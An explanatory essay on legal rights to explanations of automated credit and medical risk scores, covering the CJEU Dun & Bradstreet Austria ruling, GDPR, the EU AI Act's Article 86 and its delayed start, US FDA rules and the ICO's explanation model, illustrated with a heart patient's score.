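*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), gives a much more detailed account of what an explanation must contain. A phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the firm had reached that conclusion.

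Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but this one showed very good credit standing. She had an explanation of sorts, but it seemed to be for a different result from the one that had led to her being refused the contract. The firm refused to say more because the rest was a trade secret.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to say more. The firm challenged the order, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then declined to do so on the grounds that the firm had already said enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert to work out what the firm owed her. The expert's list was:

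1. The data about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex.
2. The mathematical formula.
3. The value that the formula gave her for each factor.
4. The ranges within which different data get the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, for example).

The expert also thought that CK should be able to check the answer, which would require the firm to give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

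The heart patient's clinic could meet most of this with one sheet of paper, since her formula has four terms. She could use her own entries to work out the 18% herself, and other patients' scores to see whether the clinic had applied the same rule to everyone. She still wouldn't know whether 18 in 100 people like her are admitted to hospital.

### What the Court required

CK's case depended on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people find out whether anyone is making such decisions about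 them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals. The Court held that it does, partly because of how the law is worded in different languages. The Dutch version refers to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information and the Polish to important information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest both that people can understand the information and that it is worth having. The Court decided that all these senses apply together. Its main argument, based on the law's purpose, was that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Ploug and Holm make much the same moral argument about patients.

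The firm therefore had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. The CJEU added that merely providing a complex formula or describing every step in the calculation wouldn't meet this duty, because neither is short and clear enough. But a firm can't avoid the duty by saying that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that, for a credit score like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

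That is a counterfactual explanation, and it suits a credit applicant fairly well. If CK learned that her address had counted against her, she could check the address or complain that it was an unfair reason. The 58-year-old could likewise use "without the diuretic you would have scored 11%" to check her record, but her clinic would have to warn her not to stop the drug.

The words "actually applied" may turn out to matter most. Dun & Bradstreet's account sounded reasonable but didn't fit the assessment that the phone company had used, and the Court said that the firm must explain the difference, if the Vienna court confirmed that there was one. By the same reasoning, a clinic couldn't discharge the duty with a language model's paragraph that didn't match the stated factors, because it would describe a procedure nobody had applied. A SHAP list is in a better position, though a court might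 still find it misleading if it didn't name the comparison group. (The judgment covers neither case.)

The judgment also doesn't address how often Dun & Bradstreet's scores had proved right. CK could receive everything the Court described and still not know whether people with her score tend to pay their phone bills. A poor record is arguably relevant to contesting a score, so the firm should disclose it, but "procedure and principles" doesn't obviously cover it. This is a large omission for someone who thinks 18% is absurd.

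The Court ruled that a firm that believes its formula is a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this rule. CK may therefore have to take an official's word that the explanation she received is true. That assurance has some value because the official, unlike CK, can look at the formula.

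### When a doctor makes the decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As Ankolekar points out, this excludes most medical AI, because a clinician usually has the final say. She calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

An earlier ruling narrows the gap a little. The German credit agency SCHUFA had argued, in effect, that it only supplied scores and that others made the decisions. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

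It isn't clear how far SCHUFA applies to medicine, because the case was about contracts. Suppose a heart clinic removes everyone who scores below 10% from its waiting list, and a doctor signs off the removals without opening the files. A patient removed this way would have a good argument that the score was the decision. The 58-year-old's doctor looks at the score, examines her and then discusses a tablet, so in her case the score almost certainly wasn't the decision. Many cases would fall between these two. In the experiment on blood before surgery, clinicians who saw the fullest explanations moved about three-quarters of the way towards the system's advice. That sounds like drawing strongly on it, but courts don't have to adopt a psychologist's measure.

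A patient therefore has a stronger claim to an explanation of the score when the doctor simply adopts it than when she makes her own judgment. This is less odd than it seems, because a doctor who makes her own judgment has reasons that her patient can ask for. The patient who loses out is the one whose doctor relies heavily on the score, but not heavily or openly enough for a court to recognize it.

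Article 15 also requires that people get meaningful information "at least" in cases of fully automated decisions. A patient's lawyer could argue that "at least" leaves room for a wider duty, but the words don't clearly create one. The GDPR also allows fully automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards for the patient in both cases.

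She also has a right of access, which doesn't depend on who made the decision. Under Article 15, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. The CJEU says the purpose is to let people check that the data are correct and used lawfully. If an entry is wrong, they can have it corrected. The Court also said that CK could use this right to obtain the credit profile that the firm had drawn up about her. A patient could presumably obtain her risk score in the same way.

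So in the EU the 58-year-old can probably get her entries and her score, but not necessarily an account of how the entries led to the score. She might spot a mistake like the copied diuretic in the entries, but she couldn't tell from them that it had affected her score.

### What Article 86 covers

The EU's AI Act contains a newer right. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an official copy of the text, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. They have this right if:

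1. The organisation using the AI system made the decision on the basis of the system's output.
2. Annex III of the Act lists the system as high-risk (but not under point 2 of that annex, which covers critical infrastructure).
3. The decision has legal effects on the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.
4. She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
5. No other EU law already gives her the same right.

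Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so a hospital couldn't avoid it merely by having a doctor make the final decision. The article seems designed for the people the GDPR leaves out. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also reads it as a right that matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

But the second condition excludes most medical software. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk either through Annex I, which lists product safety laws, including the law on medical devices, or through Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI. Article 86 applies only to systems under Annex III. Software that predicts heart failure may well be high-risk because it is a medical device, but its users would still owe patients no explanation under Article 86.

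Commentators often describe the right more broadly. Ankolekar writes that the Act requires those who use high-risk systems to explain the resulting decisions, and that many medical AI systems will be high-risk because they are medical devices. Many will be high-risk for that reason, but Ankolekar leaves out that the right covers only systems listed in Annex III. A patient who reads both statements could easily conclude that she has a right she lacks.

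Annex III does include a few uses connected with health. Among them are deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, assessing risk and setting prices for health and life insurance, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. If an insurer used the 58-year-old's score to set the price of her life insurance, she could probably demand an explanation from the insurer. She couldn't demand one under the same article from the doctor who used the same score to decide whether she needed a scan. (A formula with four terms may not even count as an AI system under the Act.)

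This makes some sense, because a doctor already has a professional duty to explain her advice, and an insurer's interests may conflict with the customer's. But the doctor's duties are about treatment, and wouldn't necessarily help a patient who wants to know how the software calculated 18%.

BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 should meet the Court's standard in CK's case, since the judges also spoke of a right to an explanation and of meaningful information. On this reading, people should learn the system's purpose, which data it used and how the data led to the result. BEUC wants the EU to publish guidelines that would encourage organisations to explain decisions before anyone asks, and require reasons within a short deadline from any that refuse. People could then take what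 they had learned to the authority that supervises AI products.

This is a campaigning organisation's view of what the law should mean. It is plausible because the two laws have similar purposes, but their wording differs. The GDPR refers to the logic involved in the automated processing, while Article 86 refers to the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The second might be more useful to a patient. If emergency software had put her at the back of the queue, she would learn more about the decision from "the nurse saw the low score, found your pulse and blood pressure normal, and agreed with it" than from a list of inputs.

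### A right with an uncertain starting date

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Medical devices are still among those products and the substance of Annex III is unchanged, according to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

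The Omnibus didn't amend Article 86. The delay covers three sections of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. Formally, patients have had the right for about two months.

However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right to an explanation doesn't yet apply. A patient could answer that Annex III already lists the system by its use, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to delay her right. She could add that they delayed the rules mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that a hospital doesn't need a technical standard to explain why she waited six hours. Her argument seems to fit the law's purpose slightly better,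 but a court could reasonably decide either way.

The amended Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one unit sold before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private hospital that kept using an unchanged program to sort emergency patients might therefore owe them no explanation under the Act for many years.

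From August 2028, the Act will require medical device manufacturers to give the professionals who use a high-risk system enough information to interpret its output. That should help the 58-year-old's doctor, if the software counts as high-risk. Whether the patient receives any of this information will depend on the doctor.

### The American test is about the clinician

American law also considers whether a professional can understand the software, but does so to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software. One condition is that the software must be meant to let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. Another is that it must not analyse medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January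 2026, but the conditions themselves are in the statute.

A company can thus avoid regulation partly by making its software easy to review. This gives it a reason to show doctors how a score is calculated, but it doesn't give patients any rights. The 58-year-old's doctor could also read all four weights in her model and still not see that it overestimates women's risk. Software that fails the test is still legal, but it is more likely to need the FDA's scrutiny, which may include evidence of how well it performs. A patient could therefore have better reason to believe an opaque score that the FDA has examined than a readable one that nobody has examined.

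Texas passed laws in 2025 requiring health professionals to disclose when they use AI in diagnosis or care. Since January 2025, California has required a notice on messages about a patient's health that were written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. These disclosures would not help the 58-year-old, who already knows that a computer produced her score. Federal privacy law also lets American patients see their medical records and ask for corrections, which would probably help her more if the diuretic entry is wrong.

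### Six explanations for a cancer patient

The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has published something close to a script for clinics, which none of these laws provides. *Annexe 1* works through an example in which a hospital uses a neural network to look for cancer on an MRI scan. The network gives a probability, and a second program highlights the part of the image that seems to contain the tumour. The hospital prepares six kinds of explanation for the patient.

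The ICO's hospital gives the first four face to face, with something in writing to take home. The other two come on paper, by email or in an app. The same plan could work for the 58-year-old, with these invented answers:

| Kind of explanation | What her clinic could say | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | "Compared with our average patient, your diuretic and your blood pressure raised the score most." | In person |
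| Impact | "The score is the reason I'm offering you a scan. It doesn't commit you to any treatment." | In person |
| Responsibility | "I decide what to recommend, so bring any questions about the score to me." | In person |
| Safety and performance | "Of women your age with scores close to yours, about 15 in 100 went into hospital." | In person |
| Data | "The model used these four entries from your record." | In writing |
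| Fairness | "We check the score separately for women and men, and it is a bit high for women." | In writing |

In the ICO's scheme, each kind of explanation has two parts, one about how the hospital and its suppliers built and manage the system and one about this patient's result. Under responsibility, for example, the hospital records who oversees the design and use of the model, and whom the patient can ask about her own diagnosis. The distinction is useful because an institution can easily describe its procedures at length without saying anything about the patient.

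Before the patient arrives, the staff who use the system learn its limits, how to interpret its results and how to weigh them against other evidence. They also plan how to tell each patient what the AI found and how much it influenced the doctor's judgement.

The example has weaknesses. The ICO says information about performance may help to reassure patients, but it should do so only if the performance is good. The ICO also calls highlighting part of a scan an intuitive way to help the patient understand, but heat maps didn't stop wrong predictions about moles from misleading lay people.

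The ICO's order of explanation is also questionable. It leaves data for the second layer, but the 58-year-old should check her four entries while her doctor is still in the room. It also leaves fairness until then, partly because it expects the data in its example to be biological rather than social. But if the clinic knows that the score is too high for women, a woman needs to hear this when she gets her score rather than later in an app.

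This version of the example dates from April 2024, and Parliament changed the British rules on automated decisions in 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Act. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on the example as a statement of current law. It is still a sensible checklist for a conversation, provided the doctor also talks about what may be wrong with the patient's heart and asks what she thinks of taking another tablet every day.
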